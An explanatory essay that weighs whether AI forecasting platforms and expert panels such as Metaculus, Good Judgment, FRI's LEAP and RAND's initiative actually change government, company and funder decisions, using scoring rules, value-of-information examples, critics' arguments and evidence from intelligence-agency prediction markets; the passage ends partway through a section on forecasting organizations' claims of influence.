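# Does AI forecasting inform governance and policy decisions?

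## What it takes for a forecast to inform a decision

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of future events using human judgement and, more recently, AI judgement. It is most useful when there is too little data for a purely statistical model. Since the early 2010s, researchers and companies have built websites that collect probability estimates from thousands of people, run contests that score those people for accuracy, and set up expert panels that answer new questions every month. Much of this work is now about AI. Forecasters estimate when AI will match human professionals, how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe, and how a particular law or safety measure would affect that risk.

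The people who run AI forecasting projects hope their forecasts will help governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders make better decisions. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, expects individuals, companies and governments to decide better when they have such forecasts. Critics, including the forecaster Nuño Sempere, reply that forecasts seldom change what anyone does. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "inform" means, since a minister can quote a forecast in a speech about a policy that was settled months before.

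### How a question becomes a probability

A forecasting platform needs questions whose answers nobody can reasonably dispute afterwards. "Will AI become dangerous?" is too vague. "Will a US federal law requiring safety tests for large AI models take effect before 1 January 2028?" comes much closer, though someone still has to write down which tests and models count. These written rules are called resolution criteria. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because two forecasters who read them differently are answering different questions. If events overturn an assumption in a question, Metaculus annuls the question and doesn't score anyone's forecasts.

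Forecasters enter their probabilities and revise them as news arrives. The site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example from its guide, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%.

Once outcomes are known, the usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and that the original 1950 formula gives figures twice as large for yes-or-no questions, which matters when comparing scores from different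 sources. The combined forecast on Metaculus scored 0.108 for questions that resolved in 2021.

Metaculus ranks its own users by a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a score that is not proper. If the score were simply the probability given to the correct answer, a forecaster who knows that a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would do better on average by saying 5%.

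A forecasting tournament is a set of such questions with a ranking at the end and often a cash prize. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the forecast probability.

### Who makes the AI forecasts

Good Judgment selects its forecasters, whereas Metaculus lets anyone forecast. It grew out of a tournament launched in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and won by the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that each year the team picked the top 2% of its volunteers, named them superforecasters and put them in groups to work together. The team then combined the forecasts and "extremized" them, which means it pushed the result closer to certainty.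 Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* reports that, by the project's own count, its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the competing teams.

Good Judgment, the company that came out of this work, sells the method. According to its *Who are the Superforecasters?*, a client brings a topic, staff turn it into questions, and a network of nearly 200 superforecasters answers them on a private site. The company also runs a public site with more than 100,000 users.

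The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, gets its forecasts mostly from experts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has surveyed computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists every month since June 2025, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* lists "decision relevance" among the panel's principles. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations totaled 1.7 million words over the first three rounds. The experts are chosen for their standing in their field and build a forecasting record later, if at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore groups LEAP with expert surveys, which are prone to framing effects, selection bias and anchoring. LEAP tries to address some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly,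 which shows who changes their mind and when.

### Four levels of influence

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to make AI developers install a costly safeguard against some serious harm. Its staff put the chance of the harm at 15%. A forecasting group then publishes an estimate of 5%. Saying that this forecast informed the agency could mean at least four things.

The weakest test of whether a forecast informed a decision is whether someone cited it in a document, a speech or a hearing. An agency passes this test by quoting the forecast in the introduction to a consultation paper. Citations are easy to count, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* points to news articles that cite its question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, will arrive. But a forecast can be cited without having influenced the decision. *Looking both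 ways*, a review of how policymakers use research, calls this "symbolic" use, in which officials cite research to justify something they have already decided for other reasons.

A speech can also quote a forecast that was misreported, and it would still count as a citation. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and readers objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. FRI corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

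A stricter standard is that the agency considered the forecast. Memos, minutes or testimony must show that officials weighed it before they decided. An internal note would meet this standard if its author compared the 5% with the staff's 15% and asked why they differ. So would a slower kind of influence that *Looking both ways* calls "conceptual", in which research changes how officials understand a problem without settling any particular choice.

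A forecast changes the choice if the agency would have done something else without it. For example, the agency might have drafted a rule and shelved it when it saw the 5% forecast. Smaller changes, such as a later start date or a narrower rule, also count. The best evidence is a record of what officials intended before the forecast arrived, because they may misremember how firm their earlier plans were.

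Last, the forecast may improve the outcome compared with the choice the agency would otherwise have made. For example, developers might save the cost of a safeguard while the harm stays as rare as the forecast implied. A single case can hardly show this. If the agency drops the safeguard on a sound 5% forecast, the harm will still occur one time in twenty, and the decision will then look like a blunder. For weather forecasts, *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes adding up the results of a whole season and comparing them with what users would have achieved from long-run averages alone. This method is hard to apply to AI regulators, who make only a handful of large decisions, few of them alike.

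Political scientists have proposed similar scales. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of research and local health policy, describes a seven-step "ladder of research utilization" that Knott and Wildavsky proposed in 1980, with implementation and impact at the top. The ladder is a little misleading here, because a forecast can reach a high step while skipping lower ones. For example, an adviser may change a minister's mind with a forecast that is never published. A wrong forecast may also change a decision for the worse.

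Accuracy is separate from this scale. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it benefits the people who use it to make decisions). When Metaculus reports that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, that is evidence of quality, but it doesn't show whether anyone made better decisions.

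### Three conditions for changing a decision

A forecast can change an important decision only if the question bears on that decision, the forecast is accurate and trusted enough, and the decision-maker is willing to use it.

Many prominent AI forecasting questions have little relevance to policy decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 round of LEAP, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming that it arrives this century. It is hard to think of a regulation that would depend on that three-year difference. A question about whether models will pass a specified danger threshold before a rule takes effect is more likely to inform a decision, provided that an official can say beforehand what each answer would lead to.

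Relevance and accuracy also conflict, which Tetlock calls the rigour-relevance trade-off. The questions in the IARPA tournament were concrete and mostly settled within months, whereas many important decisions rest on broad judgements about the distant future. In Tetlock's earlier research, as Paal recounts, expert forecasts more than five years ahead were close to random guessing. A tournament run by Norway's defence research establishment offers some encouragement. Its questions took 521 days on average to settle, about four times as long as the Good Judgment Project's, and a group of clearly superior forecasters still emerged. Most AGI questions, however, have much longer horizons.

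AI forecasts also go stale quickly. In the same LEAP round, experts forecast results on a benchmark from the research group METR that measures how long a software task, in human working time, AI can complete with 80% reliability. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the expected increase had occurred in under three weeks.

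Officials' willingness to use a forecast depends partly on temperament and partly on circumstance. They may have publicly promised a course of action, or lack the legal power to take any other. They may also dislike a number that comes without reasons they can repeat to a parliament or a court, which is one argument for publishing forecasters' explanations with their probabilities.

### What a forecast is worth

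Decision theorists combine these conditions in a measure called the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because a piece of information arrives before the decision is made. Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* states that information is worth nothing if it will not change the decision.

For example, the agency's safeguard might cost 40 and halve the probability of a harm that would cost 1,000. If *p* is the probability of harm without the safeguard, imposing it prevents an average loss of 500 × *p*. The agency should therefore act when 500 × *p* is more than 40, or when *p* is above 8%. This is a version of Palmer and Richardson's rule for weather, which is to take precautions when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they prevent.

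| Probability of harm | Expected loss with safeguard | Expected loss without | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | 50 | Leave it out |
| 8% | 80 | 80 | No difference |
| 12% | 100 | 120 | Impose it |
| 15% | 115 | 150 | Impose it |
| 18% | 130 | 180 | Impose it |
| 25% | 165 | 250 | Impose it |

At its starting estimate of 15%, the agency imposes the safeguard and expects to lose 115. Suppose it can commission a forecast that is equally likely to be 12% or 18%. Both are above 8%, so it would impose the safeguard either way. Its expected loss would be the average of 100 and 130, which is still 115, so the forecast has no value for this decision, however accurate it is.

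Now suppose the forecast will be either 5% or 25%, with equal probability. At 25%, the agency adopts the safeguard and expects to lose 165. At 5%, it leaves the safeguard out and expects to lose 50. The average expected loss is 107.5, which is 7.5 less than without the forecast, so the agency should pay at most 7.5 for it. A forecast that showed with certainty whether the harm would occur would be worth 34.

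Distrust can eliminate the forecast's entire value of 7.5. If officials start at 15% and move only halfway towards a forecast of 5% or 25%, they end up at 10% or 20%. They would adopt the safeguard in either case, so the forecast doesn't affect their decision.

The value of a forecast also depends on who uses it. Suppose a second agency is in the same position, except that its safeguard costs 70. Its threshold is then 14%, so it would use the safeguard if the forecast were 18% but not if it were 12%. The forecast that was useless to the first agency is worth 5 to this one. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, found the same pattern in real weather data. One set of yes-or-no rain forecasts gave some users up to 40% of the benefit of perfect foresight and others none, depending on what precautions cost them relative to the loss.

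Counting changed decisions can miss the value of a forecast. The forecast worth 7.5 changes the agency's choice only when it comes back as 5%. Half the time it comes back as 25%, so the agency does what it was already going to do and an outside observer sees no influence. To distinguish this forecast from a worthless one, the observer has to know what the agency would have done if the forecast had been 5%.

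As Richardson notes, the model assumes that every consequence can be given a number and that the user cares only about average losses over the long run. Neither assumption fits AI policy well, because officials disagree about how bad a harm would be and may want extra protection against an irreversible one. Such disagreements change the threshold for acting. If the first agency valued the harm at 2,000 instead of 1,000, it would act at any probability above 4%, and even the forecast of 5% would not change its decision.

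## The argument that AI forecasts rarely change decisions

Critics of AI forecasting make four claims between them: most AI forecasting questions aren't tied to a decision, the answers are too unreliable to guide policy, accurate forecasts don't reach the people who could use them, and funders have spent enough by now to expect visible results. Two of the leading critics are forecasters. Nuño Sempere belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety and runs Sentinel, which looks for early signs of large-scale global risks. Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market site Manifold for about a year.

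### Questions with no decision attached

Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasts are most valuable when commissioned for a particular decision. For example, someone thinking of founding a startup could check how often startups succeed, how often friends' startups have succeeded, and how likely each step of the plan is to work, then compare the likely earnings with those from keeping a job. Sempere's impression is that AI forecasters have instead asked questions that might help people understand the field in general.

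The examples are questions from the start of an AI progress tournament on Metaculus. Forecasters predicted how many natural language processing papers researchers would post to a preprint server between January 2021 and January 2030, what share of US GDP would come from software and information services at the end of 2030, and how much performance per dollar the best graphics chip would offer on various dates. Sempere would prefer questions such as whether a particular line of AI safety research will succeed, or whether safety organizations will have their grants renewed, but concedes that these might work less well as forecasting questions.

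The executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, makes a similar complaint in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. The director, a former policy adviser at the UK Treasury, writes that forecasters spend weeks wording questions and far less time finding out what officials need to know. Senior officials often can't tell which risks to watch, so a precise answer to a question someone else chose doesn't help them much.

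Some organizers reply that they never meant their forecasts to guide particular decisions. Eli Lifland helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress. In a comment on Abramovitch's *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), Lifland explained that the survey aims to measure how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and to find out who forecasts it best. Lifland was unsure how much the survey had achieved, and called the choice to run it again in 2026 borderline even though setting it up took only 18 hours of Lifland's time. To defend the survey this way is largely to concede Sempere's point, because the claimed benefit is a general improvement in understanding.

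A better reply is that a question can seem useless to one reader and matter to another. A forecast of graphics chip prices wouldn't help a legislator choose between two bills on deepfakes, but it might help an official drafting a rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, since cheaper chips would bring more developers under the rule. Three questions from one tournament can't show that nobody had a use for the answers, though a tournament designed around that official's problem would probably have included more specific questions.

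Prediction markets settle at a definite time, but they also have trouble connecting to real decisions and so may turn into casinos, according to Sempere (2026) in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*. Sempere contrasts them with buying shares in a company, where forecasting that a founder will succeed is also deciding to back that founder.

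Still, Sempere concluded in 2023 that forecasting "does OK" compared with other ways of making sense of AI. These include books, think-tank reports, online discussion and deferring to prominent intellectuals, none of which seemed great to Sempere either. Sempere expected forecasting to do worse than a brilliant theorist on a good day, but perhaps better than pundits.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

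A well-chosen question is useful only if the forecast is good, and Sempere gives several reasons to doubt that it will be. People improve at forecasting by making predictions and checking them, which is impossible when the answer is decades away. Habits that work for short-term forecasts may also mislead over longer periods. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2%.

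Key terms are also hard to define. Misha Yagudin, who gave Sempere early input on the essay, knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" for a forecasting question. Some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, would resolve only when it was too late to act. And if a forecast of a high risk prompts people to reduce it, nobody can tell afterward whether the forecast was right.

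One way around the long wait is to ask short-term and long-term questions together and give more weight to the long-term views of people who did well on the short-term ones. Sempere calls this a "Faustian bargain", because skill at one may not carry over to the other. FRI has since tested the idea using its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risks, so short-term scores don't yet give governments a way to choose between estimates of extinction risk.

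Subject experts and superforecasters in the tournament both underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts gave a 24.6% probability to the outcomes that occurred on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had rated 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The four mistakes are probably not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat the formula.

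One-year forecasts have done better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025 from the survey Lifland helps run.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
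| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the forecasts of revenue and public concern, which have more to do with AI's effects on society, were not. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that typical growth assumptions would have fallen well short even with the right one. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did, although most of them already expected rapid progress and serious danger. A single event doesn't prove that the 30% forecast was bad, but a safety regulator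 would care more about that question than about a mathematics score.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, accepts much of this criticism. Rosenberg replied to Abramovitch that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that FRI was trying to identify the people who forecast AI best. Rosenberg also thinks documenting the underestimates was useful. Officials who ignore forecasts still have to rely on somebody's guess. In FRI's tournament, educated members of the public scored far below both superforecasters and experts, equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

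However, more influence may make decisions worse if the forecasts are wrong. In the earlier example, the agency's safeguard was worth imposing when the probability of harm was above 8%. Now suppose the true probability is 25%, the agency's staff estimate 15%, and a panel of forecasters estimates 5%. If officials ignore the panel, they impose the safeguard, and the expected loss is 165. If they trust the panel, they leave the safeguard out, and the expected loss rises by 85 to 250.

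One reader of Rosenberg's reply raised a similar objection to FRI's work with AI companies, arguing that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may have made the companies' safety policies worse. FRI answered that the work has mostly been on biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. Their agreement is limited reassurance, since both groups can be wrong. Epoch AI points to a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological tasks.

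### Probabilities of human extinction

The most detailed argument against using forecasts in policy concerns human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the premise that a government, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, must explain to the public the forecasts it uses to restrict people's freedom. It would owe such an explanation if, for example, it stopped developers from releasing AI models openly because of a speculative future danger.

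A forecaster might justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, but the two researchers argue that nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough. A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a trusted model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but they have no comparable theory of how AI technology and its governance will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and they differ widely. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the published graph.

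Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle who is right about a rare event, because exaggerating the probabilities of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. But the two differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and the effect on their scores is small compared with the effect of luck on all the other questions. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

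Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck on every event with a probability above 1% would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score, about 1,000 of them on events rarer than 1%. The argument still holds, because FRI's whole tournament had 172 questions, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to extinction.

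Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities are still making predictions. Hickman works for Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that make sense across "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is.

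People can also use numbers to see why they disagree. In Hickman's example, one person puts extinction risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person raises their estimate to one in a thousand, while the second, who already expected such an attack, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Changes in a forecast over time may also be informative. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

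The Ukraine forecast is a good argument for watching probabilities during a crisis, but its outcome was known within three months, whereas no one will ever score a forecast of extinction. Hickman suggests that policymakers should care less about the exact estimates than about the warning signs forecasters identify. This more modest use of forecasting doesn't require anyone to trust the 3% or 0.38% estimates.

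Wide disagreement also matters more for some decisions than for others. At least three quarters of the estimates in each group are too low to justify a measure so burdensome that it makes sense only above a 20% risk. Either group's median would justify a minor precaution that makes sense at a risk of one in 10,000. The forecasts are least useful for measures whose thresholds lie in between, which may well include the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

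Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to companies and other private decision-makers using extinction forecasts, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects if the questions measure something important. In 2024 the Metaculus forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

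### Accurate forecasts that nobody uses

In the December 2025 newsletter *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, Sempere described what he calls the "Cassandra problem", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The problem is that even an accurate prediction achieves nothing unless it reaches people in a setting where they will use it. Besides the forecasts themselves, Sempere had come to value distribution (getting them to an audience) and decision support (helping that audience act on them).

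Getting forecasts to policymakers may be easier than getting policymakers to act on them. Sempere's response to the distribution problem was to post more on Twitter and to use the newsletter, which has a few thousand readers, to promote promising forecasting tools. Sempere's April 2026 newsletter quotes an essay about George H. Butler, who foresaw how a conflict would escalate. The essay argues that policymakers had foresight, but that it lost its authority once events seemed to favor the optimists.

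The Cassandra problem is a reason to spend money differently, and only indirectly a reason to spend less. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the Swift Centre's director says that the Bank of England and the team that trains the UK's 50,000 policy officials were interested in forecasting workshops. According to the director, no funder would pay for the workshops or for the six months that procurement would take, while tens of millions of dollars went to platforms and large research reports. The director has an obvious stake in this kind of work, but the complaint is specific enough for funders to check.

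The director also argues that forecasting can help even when the final advice stays the same. For example, two people in a meeting might discover that their probabilities differ by 40 percentage points, a disagreement that words like "likely" would have hidden. By the standards set out earlier, such a forecast was considered but did not change the decision, so critics who want to see different decisions would not count it as a success.

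This complaint is in some tension with the one about accuracy. If AI forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor believe extinction forecasts to be, officials are right not to read them, and better distribution would only spread the errors. Sempere's case for distribution is therefore strongest for short-term, well-defined questions, where forecasters have done reasonably well.

### What the money has bought

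Abramovitch's April 2026 essay on the cost of forecasting estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have put nearly $100 million into the field. By this account, FRI received tens of millions of dollars and Metaculus receives millions a year. The total is approximate, and Abramovitch later mentioned possibly adding up the individual grants.

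Abramovitch argues that after that much spending, supporters should be able to point to tangible gains. Animal welfare groups can point to hundreds of millions of hens no longer in cages, and a malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved. Abramovitch sees no comparable evidence that forecasts have led to better decisions. Abramovitch also argues that if forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly pay teams to produce them or subsidize markets on important questions, yet much of the money went to platforms and tools. Abramovitch's explanation is that forecasting has become part of the movement's culture and is an enjoyable game that makes people feel productive.

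Rosenberg replied that FRI's work should be compared with that of think tanks, or of public data projects such as Our World in Data, rather than with hens and malaria nets. The benefits of such work are spread across many users and hard to trace. Governments and philanthropists spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out what is likely to happen. Rosenberg also listed decisions that FRI had influenced, many of them confidential, but admitted that forecasting research had had far less impact than he once hoped.

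Abramovitch answered that diffuse benefits are hard but not impossible to measure. Our World in Data can count how often people cite and consult its work. FRI could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its research had made the change. If a better decision was worth $50 million, for example, and FRI had raised the chance of it by 10 percentage points, its contribution would be worth $5 million. Abramovitch also saw no reason to fund FRI ahead of any other organization with diffuse benefits.

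The comparison with think tanks is a fair guide to what evidence to expect. A valuable forecast may confirm an existing plan, so a lack of dramatic changes is weaker evidence against forecasting than Abramovitch suggests. But the comparison doesn't show that forecasting is good value for money. Rosenberg says that most attempts to evaluate think tanks have been disappointing, so FRI is asking donors to judge it against organizations whose own value is uncertain. Another participant said that, because nearly all of Rosenberg's examples were about AI, FRI should have to compete with everything else AI safety donors could fund, and Rosenberg broadly agreed.

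A change at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder, has made that competition more direct. It states that its Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026 and that it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It had planned to award $8–10 million through its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, but on 25 February it added a notice that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. Sempere disclosed in April that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed.

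The closure shows that a major supporter no longer wanted a separate budget for forecasting. Neither notice gives a reason, so the funder may not have concluded that forecasts fail to change decisions. Its continuing grants suggest that it still sees some value in the work. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

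## Evidence of use by governments, AI companies and funders

US intelligence agencies tried a large prediction market years before most of today's AI forecasting projects began. IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened it in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. By the time funding ran out in 2020, about 4,300 people had made around 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports.

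The agencies hardly used forecasts from the prediction market or from the Good Judgment Project's methods. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts made with the Good Judgment Project's methods in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate its training course. These interviews don't show that the market changed any decision.

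The market also had no agency to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system wasn't a research agency's job.

| Barrier | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office had the job of getting forecasts into reports, and analysts had little to gain from using them |
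| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers couldn't see what to do with a probability |
| Doubts about efficacy | 48% | Analysts and policymakers didn't know how accurate the forecasts had been |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

Some analysts may have seen the market as a threat, because it gave junior staff the same voice as senior staff and would have left a record of everyone's mistakes. One former skeptic had assumed the participants were bored colleagues without a real job. Another interviewee said most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The difference matters if the threshold for acting is 30% but not if it is 8%, and officials have to work out the threshold themselves when a market publishes only a probability.

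Many interviewees thought the market had needed a senior champion, such as an official who asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. Sixty percent would have required analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, but others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. One interviewee thought a few stories of forecasts affecting senior officials' decisions would persuade analysts more than any study of accuracy.

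The percentages are less precise than they look. Samotin and colleagues took them from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programs permanent, and counted a barrier whenever any one of the three researchers saw it in an answer. The percentages therefore measure how often a subject came up, and are weak evidence of how much each barrier mattered. The researchers also sorted the answers into five explanations chosen in advance, and the answers are interviewees' opinions about causes, which may be wrong. Many interviewees were found through earlier forecasting projects, so the group was probably more favorable to forecasting than most intelligence staff. The figure of 10 to 20 reports is one person's estimate, and it leaves out any analyst who looked at the market and revised a draft without saying so.

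### Later platforms in the United States and Britain

Later American platforms had more questions about technology and took forecasts from the public. The first was Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its successor, INFER, started in 2022 under a University of Maryland laboratory and the software company Cultivate Labs, with seed money from Open Philanthropy. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, then took over the program and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024).

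RAND's *2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* counts 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. Some concerned China's ability to build the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. To learn how US export controls were affecting China's AI strategy, RAND researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts. A fellow on the team said the results "will help inform proposed policy actions". People who write policy proposals therefore received and considered the forecasts. But the fellow was describing a future use, and RAND didn't name an export-control decision that the forecasts had affected.

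An unnamed part of the US government also asked for forecasts on a range of security questions, including China's AI technology. RAND said the purpose was to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. If the forecasts did so, that would be conceptual influence.

In May 2025, RAND (2025) still hoped to make the initiative the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy, but by August 2026 the initiative had closed. Its final totals were 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which 298 had been scored. RAND gave no date or reason in its closing notice. The archive keeps the accuracy rankings and the history of each scored question, but has no record of who used the forecasts.

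The founder of Cultivate Labs, which ran the platform's software, says clients canceled their forecasting programs because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the forecasts. In 20 years of work with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks, the founder says, no client canceled because the forecasts were inaccurate. By the founder's account, leaders ignored good forecasts of late product launches and budget overruns when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. A software seller has a reason to blame the customer, but the intelligence interviews also support this explanation.

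RAND's later paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasts to the techniques that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning.

Britain built its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, though only about 200 took part regularly each month. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023) announced that INFER and Cosmic Bazaar would post identical questions on subjects including AI and compare the answers. An INFER researcher said both platforms had already had a "positive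 impact" on policy but gave no example.

The Swift Centre's executive director has since written that the UK closed its internal forecasting market. The director probably meant Cosmic Bazaar, but didn't name it or give a date or reason for the closure. Published accounts of Cosmic Bazaar report how many people took part but not what officials did with the results, so they don't establish even the lowest level of influence.

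### How percentages disappear from official advice

A forecast may influence a government without leaving a trace in its documents. The Swift Centre's director led the UK Treasury team that handled the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. The director says that if an official puts a bare percentage in a written submission to a cabinet minister, the senior officials and private office staff who check the text will probably send it back as too technical. If the number does get through, the minister may have no idea how to use it. The director recalls working with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

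Citation counts can miss a forecast's influence as well as exaggerate it. For example, an adviser might read that a harm has a 25% chance of occurring and write a submission that recommends action because the risk is "significant", without citing the forecast. A researcher who searched the department's files for citations would find nothing, even though the forecast had changed the advice and perhaps the minister's choice.

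However, this account comes from one former official and covers one government. The same person has asked dozens of officials about the large forecasting platforms and reports. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them, and others had never heard of the platforms. If these responses are typical, clearance removes few AI forecasts from advice, because few get into the first draft.

### Claims made by forecasting organizations

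Rosenberg defended FRI's funding with several examples of FRI's influence. The best documented is a grant program from late 2023, in which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult real-world tasks. Rosenberg says that FRI's 2022 tournament partly inspired the program, and that FRI heard this from others involved.

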